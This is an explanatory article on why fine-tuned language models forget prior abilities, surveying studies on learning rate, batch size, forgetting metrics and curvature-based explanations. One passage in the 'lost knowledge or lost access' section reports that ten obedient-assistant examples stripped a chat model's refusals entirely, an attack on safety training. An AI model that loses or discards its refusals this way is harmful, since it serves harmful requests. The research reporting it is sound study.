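# Learning rate, batch size and forgetting when language models are fine-tuned

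## Fine-tuning, forgetting and the two settings

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. The model's predictions depend on its weights, and a large model has billions of them. Developers set the weights by pretraining, in which an algorithm runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on a small collection of examples that teach something specific, such as how to answer chemistry questions or call a piece of software correctly.

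Fine-tuned models often get worse at things they could do before. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when the damage is severe. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) traces the observation to experiments from 1989 and 1990, in which early neural networks lost one task while learning the next. Some recent work attributes forgetting to supervised fine-tuning itself, because the model trains on answers from an outside source and never on its own answers. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute this. They attribute much of the reported damage to settings chosen before training, chiefly the learning rate and, with it, the batch size. To judge that claim, readers need to know what the two settings do and how researchers measure forgetting, since different measures can lead to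 different conclusions.

### What one step of training does

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a target answer $y^*$. The loss is a number that says how badly the model predicts that answer, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token, given the prompt and the correct tokens before it. A correct token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

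The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, which says how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Moving every weight slightly in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plainest training algorithm, does this over and over:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k\, g_k, \qquad g_k = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch } k} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_k)$$

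where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. One such change to the weights is a step. The batch size $B$ is the number of examples whose gradients the algorithm averages for one step, and the learning rate $\eta_k$ sets how large the change is. A batch is a random handful of the data, so its gradient differs from the average over all the data; this difference, the gradient noise, tends to shrink as the batch grows.

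A large batch doesn't have to fit into memory all at once. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient accumulation, in which the computer adds up gradients from several small groups of examples before changing the weights. Joshi and his co-authors built all their batches this way from single examples, so a batch size of 64 in their work means 64 examples processed one after another, followed by one weight update.

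Most recent fine-tuning experiments on language models use Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) or a close variant instead of plain SGD. For each weight, Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, and multiplies the result by the learning rate. A weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves by roughly the full learning rate at each step, while one whose gradients keep changing sign hardly moves. Multiplying every gradient by ten does not change the step, so the learning rate approximately limits how far any weight can move in one step.

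The learning rate usually varies during a run, following a plan called the schedule. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes the common schedule, in which the rate rises linearly from near zero (the warmup) and then falls along half a cosine wave. Joshi and colleagues use the first tenth of their main runs for warmup. A reported learning rate, such as $10^{-5}$, is normally the peak. If the rate starts and ends at zero, it averages half the peak over each part of the schedule, and therefore over the whole run.

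Full fine-tuning can change every weight, whereas LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin, trained matrices to them.

### Counting the steps

An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. The number of steps in a run follows from it:

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times \text{examples}}{\text{batch size}}$$

Science, one of the tasks that Joshi and colleagues teach, consists of multiple-choice chemistry questions and has 2,674 training examples. Two epochs take about 334 steps at batch size 16, 167 at 32, and 84 at 64.

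When the number of epochs is fixed, the batch size also sets the number of steps. A run at batch size 64 updates the weights a quarter as many times as a run at 16, and each update uses a steadier estimate of the gradient. If the two finished models have forgotten different amounts, either the number of updates or the steadier gradient could be the reason. This ambiguity causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the literature on batch size.

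### Measuring gain and forgetting

The usual measures are differences in accuracy. Write $\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}$ for accuracy on the task being taught and $\text{Acc}_{\text{old}}$ for the average accuracy over a suite of other tasks. Then

$$\text{new-task gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{after}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{new}}(\text{before})$$

$$\text{forgetting} = -\left[\text{Acc}_{\text{old}}(\text{after}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{old}}(\text{before})\right]$$

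The minus sign makes a drop count as positive forgetting. Joshi and colleagues use nine categories of old tasks, including writing code, following instructions, mathematics, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests. In one of their settings, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B (an open model with about seven billion weights) on Science raised its Science accuracy from 33.9% to 68.6%, a gain of 34.6 points. Its average over the nine categories fell from 61.9% to 60.5%, which is 1.4 points of forgetting.

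The 1.4 figure is the net of gains and losses. In the same model, instruction following fell by 9 points and code rose by almost 6. *InstructReplay* (2026) uses a stricter rule that counts only declines in the average, so an improvement on one benchmark cannot offset a loss on another. The nine scores give 2.2 points of forgetting under that rule.

Gains and losses can also cancel out within a single benchmark, so a model can lose one fact and acquire another without any change in accuracy. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the individual questions that go from right to wrong, then subtract the number expected to do so by chance. A model that guesses at random between two options, both before and after training, will on average go from right to wrong on a quarter of the questions, even though it never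 knew the answers. Even the corrected count does not prove that a model has lost knowledge, because accuracy can also fall when the form of its replies changes. Harmon and colleagues describe models specialised for programming that answer a question about a US president and then continue into code, which makes it hard for the grader to find the answer.

Some researchers measure forgetting by loss on old data instead of accuracy on questions. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, define forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text, and *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) uses the same difference. Loss is more sensitive than accuracy because it registers a drop in confidence before any answer changes, and it needs no grader. But measuring it requires text that represents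 what the model saw in pretraining, which nobody outside the developer has for most public models, and its units mean little to a user. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, address the second problem in one experiment by expressing the rise in loss as an equivalent reduction in pretraining tokens. A value of 90% on their scale means that the fine-tuned model predicts old text as well as if it had been pretrained on 10% fewer tokens.

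A third family of measures tracks how far the model's outputs on old data have changed, whether or not they were right. Kalajdzievski computes the ordinary next-token loss but uses the token that the original model predicted as the target, in place of the token in the text. He bases the case for this measure on a small experiment with Meta's Llama 2 7B chat. The model answered 54.1% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions correctly before fine-tuning and 52.0% afterwards, yet the two versions gave the same answer to only 67.2% of the questions. Anywhere between 2% and about 17% of the questions could have gone from right to wrong, so the small net drop in accuracy is a poor guide to how much was disturbed. The measure's weakness is that it counts any change as forgetting, including a corrected mistake.

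These measures may rank two runs differently. Accuracy on a broad benchmark suite is the most useful measure for someone who will use the model, provided the separate scores are also reported. Loss and changed outputs are better for tracing small effects and their causes.

### Four ways to compare two runs

To test whether a larger batch reduces forgetting, a researcher would need two runs that differ only in batch size. This is impossible, because something else must change with the batch size, and the researcher can only choose what that is.

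The commonest choice is to give both runs the same number of epochs, as Joshi and colleagues do. Both then see the same data and cost about the same computation, but the small batch takes more steps. Giving both the same number of steps removes that difference and creates another: 334 steps at batch size 64 amount to eight epochs of the Science data, with four times the computation. (*Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* fixes the steps, at 1,000, though to compare network designs.)

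Alternatively, each run can continue until it reaches the same loss on the new task. Marek and colleagues do this with small models that they pretrain on English and then fine-tune on Spanish, stopping at a set Spanish loss. This prevents a run from appearing to forget less merely because it has learned less, but the runs may differ greatly in length.

In the fourth approach, the researcher tries a range of learning rates at each batch size and uses the best one for each. Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* that many earlier studies tuned the learning rate at one batch size and used a rule of thumb to set it for the others, which favours the batch size used for tuning. Even with separate tuning, the researcher still has to hold the number of epochs, the number of steps or the loss constant.

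In a hypothetical example of how much the choice can matter, someone fine-tunes a model on the 2,674 Science examples at batch sizes 16 and 64. All the gains and amounts of forgetting, in percentage points, are made up.

| What is held equal | Batch size 16 | Batch size 64 | Forgets less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two epochs, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 334 steps, gain 30, forgetting 6 | 84 steps, gain 15, forgetting 2 | 64 |
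| 334 steps, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 334 steps, gain 30, forgetting 6 | 334 steps, gain 32, forgetting 8 | 16 |
| Loss on the new task, learning rate $10^{-5}$ | 334 steps, gain 30, forgetting 6 | 300 steps, gain 30, forgetting 6 | Neither |
| Two epochs, each at its best learning rate for gain | Rate $10^{-5}$: 334 steps, gain 30, forgetting 6 | Rate $4 \times 10^{-5}$: 84 steps, gain 30, forgetting 9 | 16 |

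The run at batch size 16 is the same in every row. In the first row, the large batch seems to protect old abilities, but it has also learned only half as much. When it trains for as many steps as the batch-16 run, it forgets more, having gone over the same answers eight times. When both runs stop at the same loss, they forget about equally. In the last row, the large batch makes up for having few steps with a higher learning rate, and forgets more as a result. A paper that reported only one row could be accurate and still mislead a reader who had another row in mind.

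Something similar happened in the older dispute over whether large batches produce worse models. Shallue and colleagues, who trained more than 168,000 models, found that larger batches did better when they fixed the number of steps and smaller ones did better when they fixed the number of epochs. They concluded that much of the disagreement came from differences in these training budgets and from uneven tuning. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, responded by training an image classifier for 9,765 steps at every batch size, searching for the best learning rate each time. Accuracy on unseen images rose from 93.5% at batch size 256 to 94.9% at 2,048, then fell to 92.5% at 16,384. This refines the earlier result, since more data per step helps up to a point but very large batches do harm. Neither study measured forgetting, but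 fine-tuning comparisons also need to record whether steps or epochs were fixed and how the learning rate was tuned.

Adam's running averages discount older gradients at a fixed rate per step, so changing only the batch size also changes how much data they average over. With the default that Kingma and Ba suggest for the squared gradients, a gradient's influence halves after about 690 steps, which is 11,000 examples at batch size 16 and 44,000 at 64. Marek and colleagues (2025) reran a pretraining experiment in which small batches had seemed to do badly, and found that they became competitive once the averaging period was lengthened to suit.

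In the fourth comparison (the last row of the table), the "best" learning rate is the one with the highest new-task gain, which is how people ordinarily tune a model. If the choice had also accounted for forgetting, the run at batch size 64 might have used a lower rate, with a slightly smaller gain and much less forgetting.

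## Does a lower learning rate forget less?

In nearly every comparison on real models, which ranged from six million to fourteen billion weights, fine-tuning at the lower learning rate damaged prior capabilities less. The size of the benefit varies widely with the model and the training data.

### Nearly equal gains, unequal forgetting

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned small open models on two tasks that such models do badly. In MedCalc, the model makes a medical calculation, such as a patient's stroke-risk score, from a short clinical note. The roughly 10,100 training examples include the worked reasoning as well as the answer. In ESCI, the model labels a product as an exact match for a shopper's search, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. Each run lasted 20 epochs at batch size 16. Lin and colleagues kept the saved copy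 of the model that scored highest on the new task, as many practitioners would, and only then tested its general abilities in following instructions, solving school mathematics problems and writing code.

These are their MedCalc results at two learning rates, as percentages:

| Model | MedCalc, rate $10^{-6}$ | MedCalc, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | General, rate $10^{-6}$ | General, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
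|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |

On average, the fivefold higher rate added 2.4 points on MedCalc and removed 31 points of general ability. Gemma even learned slightly less at the higher rate, so it lost 41 points for nothing. (Its general score leaves out the coding test, on which the original model did poorly.)

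The pattern was the same on ESCI when the target answers contained written reasoning. When the target was only the label, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ did about as well as $10^{-6}$, both on the new task and on general abilities. Short targets contain fewer tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and Lin and colleagues think this is why a higher rate works for them.

Joshi and colleagues ran a finer grid on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. They tried seven peak learning rates ($5 \times 10^{-6}$, five values from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and $10^{-4}$) at each of three batch sizes (16, 32 and 64). Each of the 21 settings ran with three random seeds, always for two epochs. Besides the Science questions, they taught two other tasks:

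- ToolUse has 4,046 training examples, in which the model must choose the right call to a piece of software and fill in its arguments. The test has only 97 examples, so one example is worth about a point of accuracy.
- MBE consists of 1,501 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US bar examination, with explanations. The test has 920 questions, many of them rewordings of training questions, so a high score partly reflects recall.

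The nine categories of prior capabilities also cover truthfulness, common sense, working out what a pronoun refers to, and resisting attempts to trick the model into harmful replies. For every test except ToolUse, Joshi and colleagues used some of the questions to choose settings and the rest to measure the reported results.

For each learning rate, they used the batch size that gave the highest gain minus forgetting. This shows each rate at its best, and a careless choice of batch size could give worse results. Gain rose with the learning rate up to a point, while forgetting grew throughout. They then marked the rates whose gain came within three points of the best, because someone who looked only at the new task might pick any of them. Forgetting varied sharply among these rates. On Science and ToolUse, some of them could cause what they call catastrophic forgetting, an average drop of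 more than 12 points across the nine categories.

Science gives a sense of the price. The setting with the highest gain raised accuracy by 36.8 points and cost 8.5 points of prior capabilities. The setting with the best balance, already familiar from the definition of forgetting, gained 34.6 and cost 1.4. The last 2.2 points on chemistry questions therefore cost about seven points averaged over everything else. (Joshi and colleagues also report pairs of runs with far larger differences, but those change the batch size along with the learning rate.)

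They repeated the sweep on Qwen2.5-14B, with six rates from $10^{-5}$ upwards. High rates still caused catastrophic forgetting, so doubling the size of the model did not remove the danger. The settings with the best balance were also much the same. All of them use batch size 16, and the figures are percentage points:

| Task | 7B: rate | 7B: gain | 7B: forgetting | 14B: rate | 14B: gain | 14B: forgetting |
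|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 34.6 | 1.4 | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 26.5 | 1.3 |
| ToolUse | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 28.5 | 2.8 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| MBE | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 23.3 | 9.9 | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 19.9 | 5.3 |

MBE is the awkward case, because low rates taught the model too little law and higher ones did real damage.

The two studies seem to differ on what counts as a low learning rate. The rate that ruined general abilities in the MedCalc runs, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, is the lowest in Joshi and colleagues' grid. Much of the difference is probably due to run length. Twenty epochs of MedCalc at batch size 16 take about 12,600 steps, while two epochs of Science take 334. A rough way to account for this is to sum the learning rate over all steps. If the rate averages half its peak, the sum is about 0.006 for a full MedCalc run at $10^{-6}$ and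 0.005 for Science at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. For MedCalc at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ it is about 0.03, nearly twice the sum for Science at its top rate of $10^{-4}$. The models and tasks also differ, so the match may be partly luck, but the same learning rate is not an equivalent setting in a run about forty times as long.

### Runs that have learned equally much

Gemma's MedCalc result is evidence against the explanation that a low learning rate reduces forgetting only because the model learns less. Two groups tested this explanation directly by comparing runs at equal loss.

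Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3), each with about a billion weights. They trained mainly on the preferred replies in Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two replies. They kept the learning rate constant after a short warmup, so the schedule can't explain the results. The batch size was 256 throughout. Training ended when the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving, or after 30,000 steps. During training, they recorded the training loss and the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense.

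In all four models, runs with higher learning rates scored lower on the six tests than runs with lower rates at the same training loss. The difference therefore cannot come from the low-rate runs having fitted the training data less.

Models with equal training loss may not be equally useful, however, because a model can reach a low loss partly by memorising its examples. Rofin and colleagues say that their results cannot show how to balance forgetting against performance on new conversations. They also tested the fine-tuned models with markers separating the user's turns from the model's, but tested the original models without them. Some of the drop from the original score may come from this change of format, though the change is the same for every learning rate.

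On a second dataset, Tülu 3, they report similar results but with nearly horizontal curves. The models did most of their forgetting in the first steps, then held steady while the training loss kept falling. Joshi and colleagues also saw catastrophic forgetting begin early in a run, and concluded that training for fewer epochs would not prevent it.

In their English-to-Spanish experiments, Marek and colleagues tested how far lowering the learning rate continues to help. They stopped every run at the same Spanish loss and used very small models, with six million weights, which allowed them to try very low rates. Every model started with a loss of 3.2 on English text. Lower fine-tuning rates kept the English loss closer to that value, but with diminishing returns. Below a certain rate, the number of steps needed grew in inverse proportion to the learning rate, and the finished models were no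 better.

In the low-rate region, therefore, only the learning rate summed over all steps matters. Lowering the rate helps by moving a run out of the high-rate region, and lowering it further only slows training. If the number of epochs is fixed, as in most practical work, the run will then end before the model has learned the task.

Marek and colleagues also varied the learning rate used in pretraining and found the opposite effect, with models pretrained at a high rate forgetting less later. When they mixed old text into the fine-tuning data, a method called replay, the models could train at a high rate and reach the Spanish target quickly without much forgetting. A low rate is therefore one of several ways to limit forgetting, and its main advantage is that it needs no old data.

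### What the models lose

The average over nine categories hides a large difference between two kinds of test. Free-form tests require the model to write a reply, such as a program, a worked solution, a text that follows instructions, or a refusal. Fixed-choice tests only require it to give the correct option a higher probability than the alternatives. At the highest learning rate in Joshi and colleagues' sweep, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on the free-form tests and 3 to 8 on the fixed-choice tests. These ranges cover all three tasks and two training methods, ordinary SFT and a variant in which the model learns from its own generated answers.

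The 7B model showed a milder version of this pattern after MBE training at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Instruction following fell by 23 points, mathematics by 19 and code by 15, while general knowledge, measured by multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, fell by 0.2. The one exception among the fixed-choice tests was a test of whether the model prefers true statements to popular misconceptions, on which its score fell by nearly nine points.

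Lin and colleagues saw the same thing when they replaced their general tests with multiple-choice questions on knowledge and common sense. The higher learning rate then did much less harm. They suggest that long, structured answers are harder to preserve than short ones. A model altered by fine-tuning has more chances to make a mistake in a long answer, and an early mistake can spoil the rest.

The two groups of tests differ in subject as well as in the form of the answer. Nearly all the mathematics and programming is in the free-form group, and nearly all the factual knowledge is in the fixed-choice group. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of form from the effect of subject, and they don't establish that the knowledge survives and only the ability to express it suffers. Joshi and colleagues propose testing the same abilities in both forms, which would largely separate the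 two effects.

### Lost knowledge or lost access

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives independent evidence that a model can fail a test and still hold the knowledge it needs, which the paper calls spurious forgetting. It argues that doing a task takes both the underlying knowledge and task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to the task, and that training on something new can disrupt task alignment within a few steps but leave the knowledge intact.

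One experiment used invented people, so the researchers knew exactly which facts the model had seen. A small model first learned the birthdays, universities, employers and other details of 100,000 people from plain statements, and then learned to answer questions about them. Next it trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

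To test whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the damaged model on questions about half of the original material, then tested it on the other half. The retraining contained none of the test answers, so a model that had lost those facts should have failed. It scored nearly 100% after the first 150 steps of the damaging training, and 96% at the end of training on the new people.

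They report a similar result for safety training. Llama 2 7B chat went from refusing 100% of harmful requests to refusing none after it was fine-tuned on ten examples that recast it as an assistant that obeys every order. Fine-tuning it on ten examples of refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%.

In the experiment with invented people, the model lost access to nearly all the old answers in 150 steps at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is at the bottom of Joshi and colleagues' grid. The model was small and its knowledge artificial, so this does not overturn the results on general-purpose models, but it does show that a low learning rate does not always prevent forgetting.

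Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary models for one epoch on MetaMathQA, a large set of mathematics problems with solutions, at batch size 128. For Llama 3 8B Instruct they tried two learning rates, with these results in percent:

| Test | Original model | Rate $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | Rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.0 | 73.9 | 80.3 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.5 | 27.3 | 31.3 |
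| MMLU (knowledge in 57 subjects) | 68.3 | 54.3 | 65.7 |
| BBH (hard reasoning puzzles) | 52.9 | 9.1 | 42.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.8 | 28.9 | 61.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 84.3 | 8.8 | 78.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 74.2 | 12.2 | 71.8 |
| Average of the last five | 68.9 | 22.7 | 64.2 |

Fine-tuning at the higher learning rate gave worse results on everything, including the mathematics used for training. Forgetting was 46 points, compared with fewer than five at the lower rate.

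Random guessing would get about half of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions right, but this model got fewer than one in eleven. Its 12% on HellaSwag, which offers four options, is also well below the 25% expected by chance. Ignorance alone cannot produce such scores. The most likely explanation is that the model mostly gave replies from which the grader could not extract an answer, perhaps because it treated the questions as mathematics problems. Much of the 46-point loss would then reflect lost access to knowledge the model still had. The case also shows that fixed options protect a score only if the model can still choose one in a form the grader recognises.

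Some forgetting is of a different kind. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues studied models that had learned two sets of invented biographies and were then trained only on new ones. When the new answers resembled those in just one of the old sets, recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that set, and then slowly and permanently declined. Palit and colleagues trace the collapse to a shift that moves the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, which hides the facts but keeps them distinct from one another. In a model trained on the invented biographies, subtracting the shift removed the collapse. The slow decline came from small changes specific to each fact, which accumulated and did not reverse. When the new answers resembled both old sets, recall declined steadily, with no collapse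 or recovery.

This complicates comparisons of learning rates, because the recovery began once the model had learned the new facts, not after a set number of steps. If a run with a high learning rate and a run with a low one are stopped at the same step, one could be at the bottom of a temporary collapse and the other already past it. Comparisons at equal loss are less affected. Joshi and colleagues did not test whether a little retraining would restore what their damaged models had lost, so it remains unclear how much a low learning rate preserves knowledge itself and how much it preserves the model's access to that knowledge.

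### Across models, data and tasks

The finding holds across several laboratories, model families and measures of forgetting. It appears in Qwen, Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Hubble models trained on data about medicine, shopping, chemistry, software tools, law and mathematics, on conversation, and on Spanish text. It holds whether the comparison fixes the number of epochs or the loss. However, the largest model tested is Qwen2.5-14B, and Lin and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test larger models or mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network handles each token. Applying the finding to the largest current models is therefore an extrapolation.

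No single learning rate has proved safe either. When three models were fine-tuned on MetaMathQA at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, with the same data, batch size and number of epochs, Llama 3 8B lost 4.7 points of general ability, Ministral 8B lost 14.6, and Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.4. Lin and colleagues trained a 7B coding model on the same problems and got the best balance between task performance and general ability at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, five times the rate that worked best on MedCalc.

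The content of the training data can matter more than the learning rate. When Zheng and colleagues trained the same three models on programming exercises at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, general scores rose by 2.6 points for Llama, 2.0 for Qwen and 0.7 for Ministral. Llama's improvement came almost entirely from a gain of nearly 14 points on reasoning puzzles, and its knowledge scores barely changed. At $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the rate at which training on mathematics had badly damaged Llama's general scores, training on programming lowered them by only 0.2 points. The lower rate still gave better results on both general abilities and the programming test.

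## Why the size of the steps matters

A model's performance on old tasks depends only on its final weights, however training reached them. If small steps protect old abilities, they must lead to different final weights than large steps do, even when both models fit the new data equally well. An explanation therefore has to show how the two sets of weights differ and why one is worse for the old tasks.

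### How a change in the weights raises the old loss

Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the loss on old data, $\theta_0$ the weights before fine-tuning and $\Delta$ the total change that fine-tuning makes to them. For a small enough change,

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0 + \Delta) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) + g^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the old loss at $\theta_0$, and $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the loss's curvature, or how quickly its slope changes. The first-order term, $g^\top \Delta$, multiplies each weight's change by the slope for that weight and adds up the results. The second-order term scales with the square of the change, so halving $\Delta$ halves the first-order term and quarters the second-order one.

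In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Watts, Li and colleagues point out that long pretraining leaves the gradient of the pretraining loss small. They drop the first-order term and rewrite the rest as

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2\, \kappa$$

where $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the distance the weights have moved and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the old loss in the direction of the move. Two runs can travel equally far and forget different amounts if one of them goes in a more steeply curved direction. The gradient is small only on average over the pretraining text, though. For a single fact or a narrow skill the slope can be large, and then the first-order term matters too.

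A model with a single weight $w$ shows how step size can come in. Suppose that pretraining has left $w$ at 0, which is ideal for the old task, and that the new task would prefer $w = 1$:

$$L_{\text{old}} = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$$

Each step of gradient descent on the new task moves $w$ by the learning rate times $(1 - w)$. The new-task loss starts at 0.5, and these two runs both bring it down to 0.125:

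| Run | Learning rate | Final $w$ | New-task loss | Old-task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large step | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| Ten small steps | 0.067 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The small steps stop short of the new task's optimum, and the large step overshoots it by the same distance. The two models are equally good at the new task, but the old-task loss is nine times as high after the large step.

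With one weight, this can happen only if the runs stop on opposite sides of the optimum. If both had continued to $w = 1$, they would have ended with the same old-task loss despite their different learning rates. Real models have billions of weights and comparatively few fine-tuning examples, so many settings of the weights fit the new data equally well. The learning rate can then influence which of these settings a run reaches, even if it trains to convergence.

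### How far the approximations reach

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how reliable a purely first-order account is. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using LoRA and SGD, and tracked the margins of 64 facts that each model was supposed to keep. The margin is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival, and a model has forgotten a fact once the margin falls below zero.

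They did one reference run, then repeated it many times. In each repeat, they nudged the weights slightly at some point in the run, along one of eight directions that affected the facts, and recorded how the margins changed. They used these measurements to predict the effects of other small nudges, and the predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.974 to 0.998. But five predictions of forgetting based on the same measurements failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest one on which they had checked the method.

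The measurements support a more modest claim about whether a fact that survives the reference run would also survive if the training examples came in a different order. Su and Zhang compare $a$, how close the fact's margin came to zero during the reference run, with $R$, a limit on how far the prediction could be off because the fact's sensitivity to weight changes shifts during training. When $R$ is smaller than $a$, they can bound the probability of forgetting. Across 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and seed, the models forgot no fact with $R < a$ in 44,976 trials. A version of the bound that ignored $R$ failed on 34 facts, all with $R \geq a$. The condition $R < a$ is cautious, since only 31% of the facts met it and most of the others also survived.

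The learning rate is a factor in the formula for $R$, so a lower rate tends to bring more facts within the range where first-order reasoning works. However, these runs used plain SGD for only 40 or 80 steps. With Adam, the effect of a nudge stopped being proportional to its size after about ten steps. Most fine-tuning runs use Adam for hundreds or thousands of steps, so the first-order term describes only their beginning.

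The second-order approximation can also be inaccurate at high learning rates. When Watts and colleagues fine-tuned models with 60 million weights on computer code, it predicted the rise in pretraining loss accurately at low rates but increasingly overestimated it at higher ones. It therefore works as a rough upper bound on forgetting, but it is least informative about the high-rate runs, which cause the most forgetting.

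### More drift for the same reduction in loss

Rofin and colleagues compared how low and high learning rates change a model's internal representations. As a model reads text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. Rofin and colleagues collected these lists before and after fine-tuning and found the main directions along which each collection varied. They then measured the average angle between the two sets of directions, called the mean principal angle. This angle is zero for identical models and grows with feature drift, the change in a model's representations relative to the original.

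At any given training loss, runs with higher learning rates had drifted further. A very different measure of drift, which used a tool that breaks Gemma 3's representations into separate features, correlated almost perfectly with the angle.

To find the source of the extra drift, they examined the first 100 steps of fine-tuning, when most of the difference arose. They calculated the loss and the drift at points on the straight line between the weights before and after each step. Drift grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the line, while the loss fell fastest at the beginning and then flattened out. A longer step therefore produces more drift for each unit by which it lowers the loss.

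As an invented example, suppose a short step lowers the loss by 0.02 and causes one unit of drift, while a step twice as long lowers it by 0.03 and causes two units. Lowering the loss by 0.06 then takes either three short steps, which cause three units of drift, or two long steps, which cause four. This assumes that the drift from separate steps adds up, although steps in opposite directions would partly cancel.

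The same reasoning explains the diminishing returns that Marek and colleagues found at very low rates. Over a very short step, both the loss and the drift change almost in proportion to the step's length, so shortening the step further no longer improves the trade-off between reducing the loss and limiting the drift.

Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a diagonal linear network, a toy model simple enough to inspect directly. It multiplies each of its 100 inputs by a coefficient, which is the product of two trained weights. They set the coefficients to suit one task and then trained the network on another task that used a different but overlapping set of inputs. They gave the network fewer training examples than it had inputs, so many sets of coefficients fitted the new data. Training with small steps found a solution close to the original coefficients. Training with large steps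 also reached almost zero loss, but it wiped out much of what only the old task needed, even though the network could fit the new examples without this forgetting.

The toy model uses plain SGD and has none of a language model's complexity, so it shows only that the mechanism is possible. The measurements on real models are stronger evidence. Rofin and colleagues showed that drift and forgetting both rise with the learning rate, but they did not reduce the drift by some other means to see whether forgetting also fell.

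### Sharpness and the stability threshold

Whether a step is too long depends on how curved the loss is. If a one-weight loss has curvature $S$, a step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the optimum by $1 - \eta S$. When $\eta S$ is below 1, the weight approaches the optimum from one side. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots but still gets closer with every step. Above 2, each step lands further away than the last and training becomes unstable. The threshold is

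$$S = \frac{2}{\eta}$$

In the example with one weight, $S$ is 1, so the learning rate of 1.5 falls in the overshooting range. In a network with many weights, the curvature that matters for stability is the largest in any direction. Rofin and colleagues define sharpness as this largest curvature.

In 2021, researchers found that when networks are trained by ordinary gradient descent at a constant learning rate $\eta$, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$ and then hovers there, a state called the edge of stability. So the learning rate sets a ceiling on sharpness. Developers normally lower the rate towards the end of pretraining, which raises the ceiling. Cutting the rate to a tenth allows ten times as much sharpness. Nobody has proved that language models behave this way, since their developers use Adam and random batches instead of ordinary gradient descent.

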